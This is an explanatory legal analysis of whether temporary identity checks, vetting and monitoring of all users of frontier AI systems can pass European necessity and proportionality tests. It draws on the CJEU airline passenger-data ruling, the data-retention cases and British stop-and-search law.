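# Temporary screening of all users before access to frontier AI systems

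## What screening before use means and how necessity and proportionality are tested

Pre-use screening is a check that a person or organisation must pass before using an AI system or one of its capabilities. Banks check new customers and airports check passengers in much the same way. Frontier AI systems are those at or near the highest level of general capability available at the time. Their developers began to introduce such checks in 2025 and widened them in 2026.

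A temporary check on everyone is the hardest version to justify. Suppose testers discover that a model with five million users can guide an untrained person through an attack on a hospital's computer network. Nobody knows which users, if any, would try. The developer, or a government, decides that for the next ninety days every user must show a passport and take a live photograph before starting another session, and promises to drop the requirement once the danger has passed. Almost all of the five million want help with letters, code or homework. European courts use the proportionality test to decide when a public authority may burden so many people to stop a few. They developed the test to control states, so applying it to a software company takes some care.

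### Four kinds of check

Checks before use establish different facts, so a good reason for one may not justify another. An identity check establishes who a user is, usually from an official document and a live photograph, but not what the user intends. An age check needs to establish only that someone is over a threshold, which does not require a name. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, and asks for a selfie or a document from people who want the resulting restrictions lifted.

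Checks by nationality or country can depend on where the user is, which passport the user holds or who owns the user's employer, so the result for a Russian engineer living in Berlin depends on which test is used. These checks also tend to rely on identity checks, since a passport proves both identity and nationality. Anthropic tightened its regional rules for its model Claude in November 2026. Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, then estimated that about nine in ten active Russian accounts had met some restriction, from a request for identification to a complete block, and that fewer than 5% of the users who received such a request had passed. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports both figures without explaining how Kopylov reached them, so they are rough at best.

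Vetting means judging whether an identified user should have access, based on role, record, purpose or nationality. It can apply to organisations as well as people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that from 20 November 2026 it would screen outside services that give their own customers direct access to its models. In the hospital example, what matters is what a person means to do, and vetting comes closest to assessing that. But it is slow, and nobody can do it carefully for five million people in a week. An identity check is quicker, but it can only work indirectly, by making misuse easier to trace or by keeping a banned user from coming back.

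All four happen before use. Monitoring happens during use, when a safety classifier, a separate model, reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, whoever the user is. In practice, companies combine screening with monitoring. Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026) reports that Russian users who had to show documents in October 2026 had apparently drawn attention through suspicious activity, perhaps including the use of software that hides a user's location. Such a check is a targeted measure, applied only to people, places or uses picked out by evidence of risk. The ninety-day check is a blanket measure, which applies to everyone in a class without any reason to suspect the individual, and most of the legal difficulty comes from that.

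### The proportionality test, step by step

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 52(1) supplies standard wording for the conditions under which either right may be limited. A limitation must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be necessary and genuinely serve an objective of general interest or the rights of others, "subject to the principle of proportionality" (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Article 52*).

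The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate, older treaty with its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Its Article 8 also protects private life, and allows a public authority to interfere only "in accordance with the law" and when "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the court held that "necessary" means more than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable", and that the state has to show a "pressing social need". The court still uses that phrase in its guide to Article 8.

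The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU institutions on privacy, has turned the case law into a sequence of steps in *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) and *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures* (2019). If a measure fails one step, the assessment normally stops there, although courts sometimes take two steps together.

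To see what each step involves, suppose a city library has lost eleven old maps in a month. The city council requires every visitor, until the end of the summer, to show an identity card at the front door, where a clerk will write down the number. The rule also covers people who come in to read the newspapers or get out of the rain.

**Legal basis.** The council needs a published rule that it has the power to make, precise enough for visitors to know what to expect and for clerks to know the limits of their authority. A notice taped to the door by the head porter is not enough. Hungary lost *Vig v. Hungary* (2021) on this point because its law placed no real restriction on enhanced police identity checks and provided no real review of them. Such a finding is enough for a violation, so the European Court of Human Rights does not then need to ask whether the checks had a good purpose. The EDPS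 also asks whether the measure empties the right of its content altogether, which writing down a card number does not do.

Protecting a public collection is plainly a **legitimate aim**, and judges rarely spend long on this point. The evidence behind the aim deserves more attention. The EDPS wants the problem to be "concrete and not merely hypothetical", with facts or statistics that other people can verify. Eleven missing maps meet that standard, but a rumour about thefts in another town does not.

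**Suitability** means that a measure helps to achieve its stated aim. A list of card numbers might deter a thief or give the police a lead, but it will do very little if the thief works in the building. The measure need not solve the whole problem, but it must have a real connection to the aim. If that connection depends on a judgement about a person, the quality of the judgement matters too. In a 2018 case about a psychologist's report on an asylum seeker's sexual orientation, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a report could be suitable only if it used sufficiently reliable methods.

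*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) draws a broader rule from the Indian Supreme Court's privacy judgment in *Puttaswamy* (2017), which also requires legality, a legitimate aim and proportionality. The paper proposes that when a measure's benefit depends on an inference about someone, the benefit should count only as far as evidence supports the inference. Courts do not have to follow this rule, but it fits vetting well because a government that claims to keep hostile users out should be able to show that its vetters can recognise them.

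**Necessity** means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim about as well. The library scheme fails this test because staff could ask for identification only from readers who request maps, or check bags at the door of the map room. If the map cabinet has a lock that nobody uses, the council should start by locking it. The EDPS requires alternatives to be real and comparably effective, and accepts that several of them together may replace one intrusive measure. It does not accept convenience or lower cost as a reason for choosing the more intrusive option. The council must also explain why its existing precautions are insufficient.

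**Proportionality in the narrow sense** is the test of whether a measure's benefit outweighs the burden on the people it affects. If the maps instead hung all over the building and only a check at the front door would protect them, the scheme would be necessary. The council would still have to weigh protecting the maps against the burden on several hundred visitors a day, some of whom have no papers and would stop coming. The EDPS considers the number of people affected, the kind and amount of data, how long the data are stored and what they reveal about private life. Safeguards can change the result, for example if the clerk destroys the list every Friday. The EDPS's short guide also lists an expiry date, on which the measure ends unless a new decision renews it, among the changes that can let a measure pass when it would otherwise fail.

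How much the data reveal about people is likely to matter a great deal for AI systems. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted the names of people whose SIM cards had been active in a stolen phone over twelve days. The Court of Justice did not consider this a serious interference, because names alone reveal little about how people live. It called the interference particularly serious in *Tele2* (2016), where the law required telecommunications companies to keep everybody's traffic and location data, from which an official could reconstruct habits, movements and friendships.

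A passport check for an AI model resembles the Spanish case as long as the developer keeps names separate from conversations. It becomes more like *Tele2* once somebody can match a verified name to months of questions about an illness or a divorce. Software that compares a live photograph with a passport picture also uses biometric data, for which the EDPS sets a higher threshold. Monitoring, which people often propose as the gentler alternative to screening, involves reading the conversations. It spares most users any inconvenience but may intrude on their privacy more than screening does, so the comparison at the necessity step depends on how each system stores and links its data.

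### Why blanket measures face stricter scrutiny

A blanket measure mostly affects people who have given no cause for suspicion. If one user in 100,000 in the hospital example meant harm (an invented rate), the check would apply to fifty such people and 4,999,950 others. The state has to justify the burden on those others entirely by the check's usefulness against the fifty.

The leading example from the European Court of Human Rights is *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). British police kept people's DNA samples and fingerprints even after they were acquitted or the charges against them were dropped. The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life* explains that the practice had a legal basis and a permitted aim, the prevention of crime, but failed because it was a blanket measure with no exception for such people. The applicants had at least once been suspects,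 unlike ordinary users of a language model.

*Tele2* supports the same conclusion. The retention law was not limited to a period, an area or a group likely to have some link with serious crime, and the Court of Justice held that fighting serious crime could not by itself justify retention on that scale. In 2017 the EDPS raised a similar objection to the EU's planned travel authorisation system, which would check visa-exempt visitors before they travel and so resembles screening before use quite closely. Every applicant would go through automated screening rules although only a limited number posed any risk, and many harmless people could be refused if the risk indicators were too broad.

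A time limit makes universal screening easier to justify, but it is not enough on its own. The EDPS treats a short limitation on rights as less intrusive than a long one, and a limitation on part of a population as less intrusive than one on the whole. A ninety-day check on everyone is short but still covers all users, so whoever proposes it has to explain why everyone must be included.

A serious argument for checking everyone is that officials who may choose whom to check may choose by skin colour, surname or passport, and the person they stop will find this hard to prove. A universal check leaves no room for that choice and carries no stigma. In cases such as *Basu v. Germany* (2022) and *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with the duty of authorities to investigate whether racist attitudes lay behind an official act. In *Huber* (2008), the Court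 of Justice ruled against Germany's use of a database to fight crime because it held data on resident citizens of other EU countries but not on Germans. The judges reasoned that crimes are prosecuted whatever the offender's nationality, so the two groups were in the same situation for that purpose.

The European Court of Human Rights also recognises the practical merits of general rules. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013) and *L.B. v. Hungary* (2023), it accepted that a legislature may prefer a general rule to case-by-case examination, even if the rule produces some hard cases. The court looks closely at how well parliament and the national courts examined the need for the rule. It has refused to allow the same latitude when someone stands to lose their only home, because the intrusion is too great for a rule that ignores individual facts.

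The fairness argument is strongest against selecting people by nationality or appearance, and much weaker against selecting them by what they do. A library that asks every map reader for a card treats all map readers alike, and a developer that asks for identification from everyone who wants one dangerous capability is just as even-handed. Equal treatment is a reason to apply the same rule to everyone in a class, but how large the class should be is a question of necessity.

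### Whom the rules bind

Fundamental-rights tests bind public authorities. Under Article 51(1), the Charter applies to EU institutions and to member states "when they are implementing Union law". The Court of Justice has read those words broadly. According to Stanley's *When does the Charter of Fundamental Rights apply to member states?*, the Court seemed in *Fransson* to extend them to any case in which national legislation falls within the scope of EU law. The European Convention binds the states that have joined it. The United States Constitution also mainly restrains government, though American courts use different tests.

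A company that introduces a check on its own initiative therefore does not usually have to pass the test in Article 52(1), but it must still obey ordinary law, some of which imposes similar requirements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection statute, requires data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than the purpose needs. The EDPS points out that necessity is also a condition of nearly every ground on which EU law permits the processing of personal data. A developer that needs to know only that a user is an adult will struggle to justify keeping a scan of the user's passport.

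Consumer law may restrict unfair terms, and discrimination law may forbid refusing customers on grounds such as ethnic origin, although countries differ on whether nationality counts. Paying customers may also have a claim under their contract. Some Russian users told Kommersant that they lost access to Claude straight after submitting a passport, with a paid subscription still running. Anthropic does not officially offer the service in Russia, which probably weakens any claim they have, but a paying customer in a supported country would have a stronger one.

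States have a positive duty under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights to protect private life between private parties, so they still have obligations when companies do the screening. The European Court of Human Rights applied this duty in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case involving a private employer.

When a company screens users because a statute requires it, the state has to justify the check under the full test, even though the company carries it out. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice considered an EU directive that obliged telephone and internet companies to store communications data for between six months and two years. The Court treated that obligation as an interference in its own right, and the authorities' access to the data as a further one. A law that made AI developers collect users' passports would likewise need one justification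 for collecting them and another for giving the police access to them.

Informal requests are harder to classify because an official may phone a company, which then agrees to introduce the check as its own policy. The European Court of Human Rights can hold a state responsible for acts with "sufficiently direct repercussions" on Convention rights, so a user might argue that the request was the real cause of the check and had no basis in any published law. The company would reply that it made its own decision. The outcome would depend largely on what the official asked for and what would have happened if the company had refused, and users rarely have documents showing either.

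### Localised and emerging risks

A localised risk is confined to a place, a group or a capability. An emerging risk is one for which the evidence is growing and the scale is still unknown. A danger can be both, because the first term describes where it lies and the second describes how much people know about it. The hospital example is both, since the danger is tied to one capability and nobody can yet say how many people would use that capability.

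When a risk is localised, a blanket check is hard to justify as necessary, because restricting only the dangerous capability may achieve as much without affecting everyone else. When a risk is emerging, the first difficulty is evidence, since the EDPS asks for a problem that is real, present or imminent. The EDPS also warns that proportionality is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to judge when only the benefits or only the drawbacks of a measure are known.

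The precautionary principle supports acting early, but also starting small. Defenders of early screening argue that if the possible harm is grave, a government should act before the harm is certain, which is a fair point about hospitals. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) applies the principle to the measure as well. When lawmakers cannot foresee how a new system will affect people's rights, it suggests that they introduce the system in stages and prefer a tool with known error rates to an untested one.

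Lawmakers can deal with part of the uncertainty when they draft the measure. The EDPS advises them to state the level of threat, for example "a temporary high-level threat", keep that assessment up to date and lift the measure when the threat recedes. It also wants independent oversight, so that a temporary measure does not become permanent. A temporary check would then have an expiry date and a trigger, which is the evidence of danger required before the check may begin. The Court of Justice has set a threat standard of this sort for airline passenger data. In the hospital example, the trigger could be a test result that outside experts have reproduced. On the ninetieth day, the government would have to produce current evidence of the same quality or let the check lapse.

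## Airline passenger data in the EU

The closest thing in European law to a written rule for temporary blanket screening comes from air travel. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) set it out in Case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, named after the Belgian human rights association that brought the case. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) established when a member state may check every passenger on flights inside the EU for links to terrorism or serious crime, and how far the state may go when it lacks sufficient grounds to check everyone.

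### Booking records and how officials check them

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking. If a teacher from Ghent books a weekend in Lisbon with a friend, her record holds her name, phone number, travel dates, and payment and baggage details, and it links her to the friend because both are on one reservation. Although each item reveals little by itself, the Court found that such items together can reveal a person's travel habits, relationships, finances, diet or state of health.

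Under the PNR Directive, which the EU adopted in April 2016, airlines must send these records to a national passenger information unit, a body closely linked to the police. The duty covers everyone who flies between the EU and a country outside it. Member states may add flights inside the EU, and most did, according to eucrim's *CJEU*, a report in a journal on European criminal law. The authorities may use the records only against terrorist offences and serious crime, meaning listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

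The unit checks passengers in two stages before they arrive or depart. Software first compares every record with databases and with criteria that officials set in advance, such as a way of booking that investigators associate with drug smuggling. An official then reviews each match, and the unit passes the passenger's details to the police or another authority only if the official confirms that the passenger needs a closer look. The directive required units to keep every record for five years and to mask identifying details after the first six months.

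Belgium's law of 25 December 2016 went well beyond the directive. It covered all flights within the EU as well as trains, buses and ships, and placed duties on tour operators. Officials kept the records in one database with the identity data that airlines collect for border control. Officials could also use the records to support monitoring by the intelligence services and to combat illegal immigration. The Ligue des droits humains asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law in July 2017, and in October 2019 that court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

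### The rule for flights inside the EU

The CJEU found "undeniably serious interferences" with privacy and data protection, but it kept the directive in force by reading several provisions more narrowly than the text suggests. The court's rule for temporary screening comes from its reading of the option to extend the directive to flights within the EU.

A state may cover all such flights only if its own assessment gives it "sufficiently solid grounds" to believe it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The measure may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the state may extend it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check whether the threat exists and whether the state is observing the safeguards.

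The word "foreseeable" allows a government to act before an attack is imminent. But the government must point to a threat that it faces itself, which requires more than the permanent risk that someone will commit a serious crime.

Without such a threat, the state may cover only certain routes, travel patterns or airports, and only if it has indications that justify doing so. It must review the choice regularly. Belgium could check the teacher from Ghent simply because she is flying while a qualifying threat lasts, but afterwards it would need indications that justified covering the Lisbon route, her airport or her pattern of travel. The Court held that the same conditions apply all the more to trains, buses and ships, because covering them as well makes the interference more serious.

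The Court only briefly justified covering everybody. Normally a state must show an objective connection between the people whose data it collects and the danger it wants to prevent. The Court held that a terrorist threat can itself establish that connection. This is generous to governments, because even if a real threat means that a dangerous person may be travelling, it doesn't show that booking records will reveal who it is.

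### Why flights to and from other countries are different

The Court required no finding of a threat for flights that cross the EU's external border. It relied on its 2017 opinion on a planned passenger-data agreement with Canada. Automated checks speed up security at borders and are meant to find, among all passengers, people whom nobody suspected. If a state exempted some groups or places of departure, dangerous travellers could use the exemption to avoid the check.

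That argument does not fully explain the distinction, since a terrorist can avoid a selected route within the EU just as easily. Free movement explains more of it. EU citizens have a right to travel between member states, and the EU has committed itself to removing border controls on people at its internal frontiers. The Court held that systematic processing of passengers' data could deter people from using that right, so a state has to justify this restriction too. A passenger from Brussels to Marrakesh goes through a border check anyway, while a passenger to Lisbon normally does not. The EU's legislators had also made coverage compulsory for external flights but left each state to decide whether to cover internal ones.

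A government that wanted to screen every user of an AI system would probably argue that attackers would join any group it exempted. The comparison with an external border is weak, because nobody passes through a state checkpoint to use a language model. The comparison with internal flights is also imperfect, since the EU's free-movement rules do not protect access to software as such. Legal limits on screening AI users would have to rest mainly on privacy and data protection.

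### The telecommunications cases behind the rule

The threat standard comes from *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian laws that made telecommunications companies keep traffic and location data on all their customers. The Court upheld its position in *Tele2* that fighting crime cannot justify such general retention, but it made an exception for national security. A government facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, subject to binding independent review.

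In *Ligue des droits humains* the CJEU applied those conditions to passengers by analogy. It again reasoned that terrorism can seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, and that its nature and gravity set it apart from the general and permanent risk of serious crime, so it can justify measures that ordinary policing cannot.

Other rulings from 2022 kept the exception narrow. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (April 2022), which arose from an Irish murder conviction, the Court refused to treat even particularly serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security. *SpaceNet* (September 2022) concerned a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. The Court held that general retention to fight serious crime was unlawful even for these short periods.

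The Court later relaxed its approach for data that reveal less. A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in April 2024, concerned a French agency that identified people suspected of online copyright infringement by matching their internet addresses to names. The Court accepted that companies could keep everybody's internet addresses, even to fight ordinary offences, provided they kept different categories of data so strictly separate that nobody could draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. The ruling strengthens the case for keeping verified names separate from conversations in an AI system.

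Passenger records fit awkwardly into this series because the Court allows checks on everyone on external flights to fight serious crime, even without a special threat, but forbids general retention of location data for the same purpose. This may be partly because booking records cover only one aspect of life. The Court relied on that fact when it held that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact.

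### Error rates and human review

The judgment contains some of the few official figures on how well a blanket check of this kind performs. According to a European Commission working document of July 2020, human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 cleared at least five out of every six people the automated processing had flagged, and sent the rest on for further examination.

The figure shows that an automated hit, on its own, is poor evidence against anyone. It covers only people whom the software flagged, so it does not mean that the system wrongly flags five-sixths of all travellers, and it does not measure how many dangerous passengers the software missed. A match that survives review is only a reason for the authorities to look more closely, not proof of a crime.

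The CJEU accepted that these errors limited the system's suitability but held that they did not make it unsuitable. Automated checks had already identified some passengers who presented a risk, and human review could catch the mistakes. The Court therefore relied heavily on the reviewers. States must give them clear and objective criteria, and no authority may take a decision that significantly affects a passenger solely because of an automated result.

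The same concern led the Court to exclude self-learning systems. The directive refers to criteria that officials set in advance, which rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, an official cannot review the hit properly and the passenger cannot challenge it in court. Software with fixed criteria remains lawful. This part of the judgment interprets the wording of one directive, so it does not automatically ban safety classifiers in AI systems. However, the reasoning about review and challenge would also apply to a public authority that used such a classifier to refuse people access.

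Officials may compare passenger records only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert, and they must use those databases to fight terrorism or serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. The criteria they use to screen passengers must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against, and must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, even if the criteria are neutrally worded. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria to them during the administrative procedure. A court hearing a challenge must be able to examine the criteria.

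### Six months of storage

The Court treated the checking and storage of data as separate measures. It allowed units to keep every covered passenger's record for six months, which gives investigators time to search for people who were not under suspicion when they flew. After that, a unit may keep a record for the remaining four and a half years only if objective evidence, such as a confirmed match, suggests that the passenger may present a relevant risk, so it would have to delete the teacher's record.

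Investigators need new circumstances to justify looking at a record after the journey. Except in urgent cases, they also need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The passenger information unit cannot give that approval, because it passes its results to police and other agencies, which may also second staff to it.

The Court also barred Belgium from using the records for border control or for general monitoring by its intelligence services, and from keeping them in a single database that officials could consult for such purposes. The Belgian Constitutional Court asked whether it could temporarily keep an unlawful scheme running to avoid disruption, and the Court refused. A government that introduces a blanket check under a defective law therefore cannot count on being allowed to continue the check while it fixes the law.

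### The criticism and the governments' reply

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Court had kept the system's basic premise. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) argued that everyone on an external flight remains a suspect until a database search or an algorithm clears them. EDRi also noted that the Court had struck down the EU's data-retention directive in 2014 and blocked the Canadian agreement in 2017, but chose in 2022 to save a comparable law by reinterpreting it.

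EDRi's criticism of the error figures is harder to answer. It argued that if "some margin of error" can include a rate above 80%, the Court has set no real limit on how inaccurate an automated check may be, as long as a person reviews the results. It added that reviewers may be inclined to trust the machine. Reviewers rejected five in six hits, so they were clearly not approving everything, but the figure does not show how many of the hits they confirmed were also wrong.

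Some lawyers doubted that upholding the directive in a narrower form had helped anyone. Christian Thönnes, then a doctoral researcher at a Max Planck Institute, wrote in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that the Court had cut back almost all the directive's central provisions while still upholding indiscriminate surveillance. He suspected that a clear annulment might have served the security authorities better than years of litigation over the new conditions. Catherine Forget, who argued the case for the association, called the judgment a "victory", according to eucrim.

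The governments' main complaint was that they could not select flights sensibly. In September 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired meetings of the member states, reported that many delegations saw "significant disadvantages" in covering only some internal flights. Its note, summarised in Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights, Member States seek a response*, also recorded some delegations' view that a terrorist threat is hard to quantify and rarely confined to a particular period. According to a paper for the Council of the EU, internal flights made up about three-quarters of the workload of some states' passenger information units.

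Austria criticized the trigger, arguing in comments to the Council of the EU (2022) that a state would mostly be unable to identify an immediate threat at short notice and that no national authority was likely to produce the required analysis in time. Greece's passenger information unit, quoted in Statewatch's *EU travel surveillance member state comments on improving compliance with court ruling*, did not consider it "ideal" for governments to justify a terrorist threat before a court.

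Austria's point has some force, because intelligence about attacks is often vague and a rule that demands a precise forecast would be useless when a government most needed it. But the Court accepts a threat that is foreseeable, even if it is not immediate. The workload figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since it measures how much units rely on data from internal flights, not how many serious offenders they found that way. And if a threat really has no beginning or end, a temporary measure may not suit it.

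The Czech government suggested "filtering", in which software would compare the records of all passengers travelling within the EU with alert databases, and officials or an independent body would then remove the false matches. Fewer people would come under scrutiny, but the state would still receive every passenger's data, which is already an interference with privacy.

### What states have done since

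Belgium's government wanted to keep the coverage broad, and in autumn 2022 it proposed joint risk analyses so that states could "justify the need to collect information for a large majority of intra-EU flights", according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply with latest Court*. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, titled its article on these discussions *EU travel surveillance: member states seek to circumvent court judgment on PNR*. The Belgian proposal started from the result that governments wanted, although joint analysis can be proper because threats cross borders.

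The Belgian Constitutional Court gave its final ruling in October 2023. It found that the terrorist threat had been genuine and present when parliament passed the law in 2016 and still was (*The Court partially annuls the Law that requires the communication of passenger*, 2023). The judges cited Belgium's central position in Europe and the many international institutions it hosts. The system therefore continued to cover all internal travel under the law.

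In the same ruling, the judges annulled the use of passenger records for general intelligence monitoring and the storage of border-control data in the same database. They required an official to review each hit within 24 hours and units to delete, after six months, the records of passengers who presented no risk. They also told parliament to review the law periodically in light of the official threat assessment, with the first review due within three years.

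The Belgian court's reasoning about the threat shows how much a national court can weaken the European rule. Belgium's geography will not change, and the institutions in Brussels are unlikely to leave. If the threat assessment relies heavily on such facts, the state can renew a temporary measure indefinitely. Three years is also a very long time to wait for a review of a power whose lawfulness depends on a current danger.

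Elsewhere, progress was slow. In March 2025, nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) urged states to amend their laws "as soon as possible". The board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, made this call in *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025).

EU legislators adopted the selection of flights, which many governments had called impractical. Regulation 2025/13 covers advance passenger information (the identity and flight data that airlines collect) and its transfer to the passenger information units. The European Parliament describes a central router that passes data to the units for external flights and "selected intra-EU flights". States must select the intra-EU flights before the router can pass on their data, and eucrim notes that the regulation specifies what the states' assessment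 must contain.

### What the rule demands of a temporary screen

A government applying this rule to an AI system would need to point to a comparably serious threat. Cybercrime is on the directive's list of serious offences, but serious crime alone does not justify covering all internal flights. In the hospital example, the government would have to show that the attacks it feared could endanger the country's essential functions. Even with a laboratory result showing that a model can help an attacker, it would also need grounds to believe that attackers are likely to use the model.

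The Court set no maximum period, so the law needs an expiry date. Belgium's experience suggests that permanent features of the country should not be the grounds for any extension.

The reviewer needs the power to end the measure and must be independent of the body that runs it. Passenger information units are not allowed to approve access to their own records. By the same logic, a safety agency that ordered a check on all AI users could not also confirm that the danger justified it.

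The state must also have a targeted version ready, because the blanket version becomes unlawful once the threat passes. For air travel, that means a list of routes or airports. For an AI system, it might mean checking only people who request the dangerous capability, or accounts whose behaviour suggests risk. The developer would have to build the targeted check before the blanket one began. Otherwise, the government could end up arguing on the ninetieth day that selection cannot be done in time, which was Austria's argument.

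## Stop and search in Britain and border checks in the Schengen area

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let British police search people in an authorised area without suspecting them of anything. Each authorisation was limited to 28 days, but a senior officer issued another whenever one ran out, and the power covered the whole of London for nearly nine years. Amsterdam kept renewing a search zone in a similar way, and several European countries have done the same with border checks. Courts condemned some of these measures and upheld others, and their reasons help establish what a government must prove when it wants a temporary check to continue.

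### Section 44 and its 28-day limit

The European Court of Human Rights' *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010) describes a power with three stages. First, a very senior police officer authorised searches for up to 28 days in an area that could be as large as the force's whole territory. The officer only had to consider the authorisation "expedient for the prevention of acts of terrorism". The authorisation then lapsed unless the Home Secretary confirmed it within 48 hours. The Home Secretary could shorten or cancel it but could not redraw the area. Finally, any constable in uniform could stop people there and search them for articles that terrorists might use, even without suspecting that they carried any. Refusing was an offence. The police did not publish the authorisations, so people could not know they had entered a search area.

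*Stop and search under the Terrorism Act 2000*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, explains that Parliament meant the power as a short-term measure for exceptional cases. For instance, if someone threatened to bomb St Paul's Cathedral on a particular day, police could set up a zone around the building and search everyone who entered.

The Metropolitan Police, however, authorised searches across their whole district for the full 28 days from 19 February 2001, the day the power came into force, and renewed the authorisation each time it expired. Kevin Gillan and Pennie Quinton challenged this practice after officers searched them near an arms fair in east London in September 2003. Gillan was cycling to a protest against the fair, and Quinton, a journalist, had come to film the protest. The officers found nothing incriminating on either of them.

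The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their case in 2006. Lord Bingham counted eleven constraints on the power, including the 28-day limit and the minister's confirmation. He accepted that monthly renewal might become a "routine bureaucratic exercise", but thought the evidence showed that it had not. He attributed the repeated renewals to Parliament's caution in refusing to grant the power permanently, which meant the police had to keep asking for it. On that view, a time limit is an effective constraint as long as somebody makes a new decision each month, even if the decision is always the same.

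### What the searches found

According to official counts, police searches under section 44 rose from 33,177 in 2004/05 to 44,543 in 2005/06. They reached 117,278 in 2007/08, after an attempted bombing in London's Haymarket. The Metropolitan Police carried out 87% of that year's searches.

The 2005/06 searches led to 105 arrests in connection with terrorism, or about one for every 424 people searched, and to 458 arrests for other matters. But an arrest is weak evidence that police have found a terrorist. Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported in 2009 that none of the many thousands of section 44 searches had resulted in a conviction for a terrorism offence.

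The figures for terrorism-related arrests in 2009/10 are inconsistent. The Independent's *101,000 stop and searches. No terror arrests* reports a Home Office count of 101,248 searches in England, Wales and Scotland, with 506 arrests, none of them related to terrorism. The Independent's *Stop and search* gives two terrorism-related arrests for the same year, from later Home Office figures for England and Wales alone. England and Wales cannot have had more such arrests than all of Britain, so the Home Office must have revised the figure or counted differently. With either figure, only a tiny fraction of searches led to a terrorism-related arrest.

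Defenders of the power could reply that arrests do not measure deterrence. Lord Lloyd, a judge who reviewed an earlier version of the power in 1996, found reason to believe that the prospect of police road checks deterred terrorists to some extent, and he found that alert officers on patrol had intercepted several terrorists. The deterrence argument is reasonable, but it would justify searches anywhere and at any time, because nobody can count the attacks that searches prevented.

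Lord Carlile better tested whether the power was necessary by looking at Scotland, where police had never used section 44 by the time of his report on 2005. He doubted that Scotland was less at risk than other parts of the country outside London, and concluded that other powers were adequate for most purposes. By 2009 he could see no justification for covering Greater London permanently. In May 2009 the Metropolitan Police themselves proposed to keep the power around important sites and, in most other places, to search only people whom officers had grounds to suspect, which suggests that they could have used a targeted version from the start.

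Even so, Lord Carlile wrote in every report that section 44 remained necessary and proportionate to the terrorist threat. He objected to how widely the police used it, but he had no power to change that.

### Why the European court condemned the power

In January 2010, the European Court of Human Rights disagreed with the House of Lords and found a violation of Article 8. The judges held that the stop and search power was not "in accordance with the law", because the law gave people too little protection against its arbitrary use. They therefore did not decide whether it was necessary or proportionate, so *Gillan* does not establish that searches without suspicion are always excessive or that the terrorist threat was too slight to justify them.

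The first problem was the authorisation. "Expedient" means only helpful, so nobody had to assess whether the searches were necessary or whether their benefits outweighed the intrusion. The minister could refuse or shorten an authorisation, but apparently no minister ever had. The police could draw the boundary around all of Greater London and renew the 28 days indefinitely, so the judges concluded that the limits on time and place had not been a real check. Lord Carlile could criticise an authorisation in his annual report but could not cancel it.

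The judges were even more concerned about the individual constable, who could act on a hunch and did not have to suspect the person of anything. Someone who believed an officer had stopped them because of their race or politics could hardly prove it, since the officer did not need a reason. Official figures showed that searches fell disproportionately on black and Asian people. Lord Carlile had also heard of officers stopping white people merely to balance the statistics, which was unfair to them and useless against terrorism.

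An identity check on every user of an AI system would largely avoid this second problem, and it would also be easier to foresee. The judges rejected the British government's comparison of section 44 with airport searches because air travellers know about the search beforehand and can leave things at home or walk away. Someone asked for a passport on a login page can also close the page, although this is a poor choice if their work depends on the system. The first problem would still apply in full, because a minister who could order the check whenever it seemed "expedient", and extend it every ninety days, would have a power very much like section 44.

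### The narrower replacement

The judgment became final in June 2010, and from July the police could no longer use section 44 to search people without reasonable suspicion. The government replaced the power by emergency order in 2011, and Parliament made the replacement, section 47A, permanent in 2012.

Section 47A still allows searches without individual suspicion, but a senior officer must first authorise them. The officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place, and must reasonably consider that the authorisation is necessary to prevent it and that it covers no larger an area and lasts no longer than necessary. The government's *Explanatory memorandum* to the 2011 order calls this a "significantly higher threshold" than expediency.

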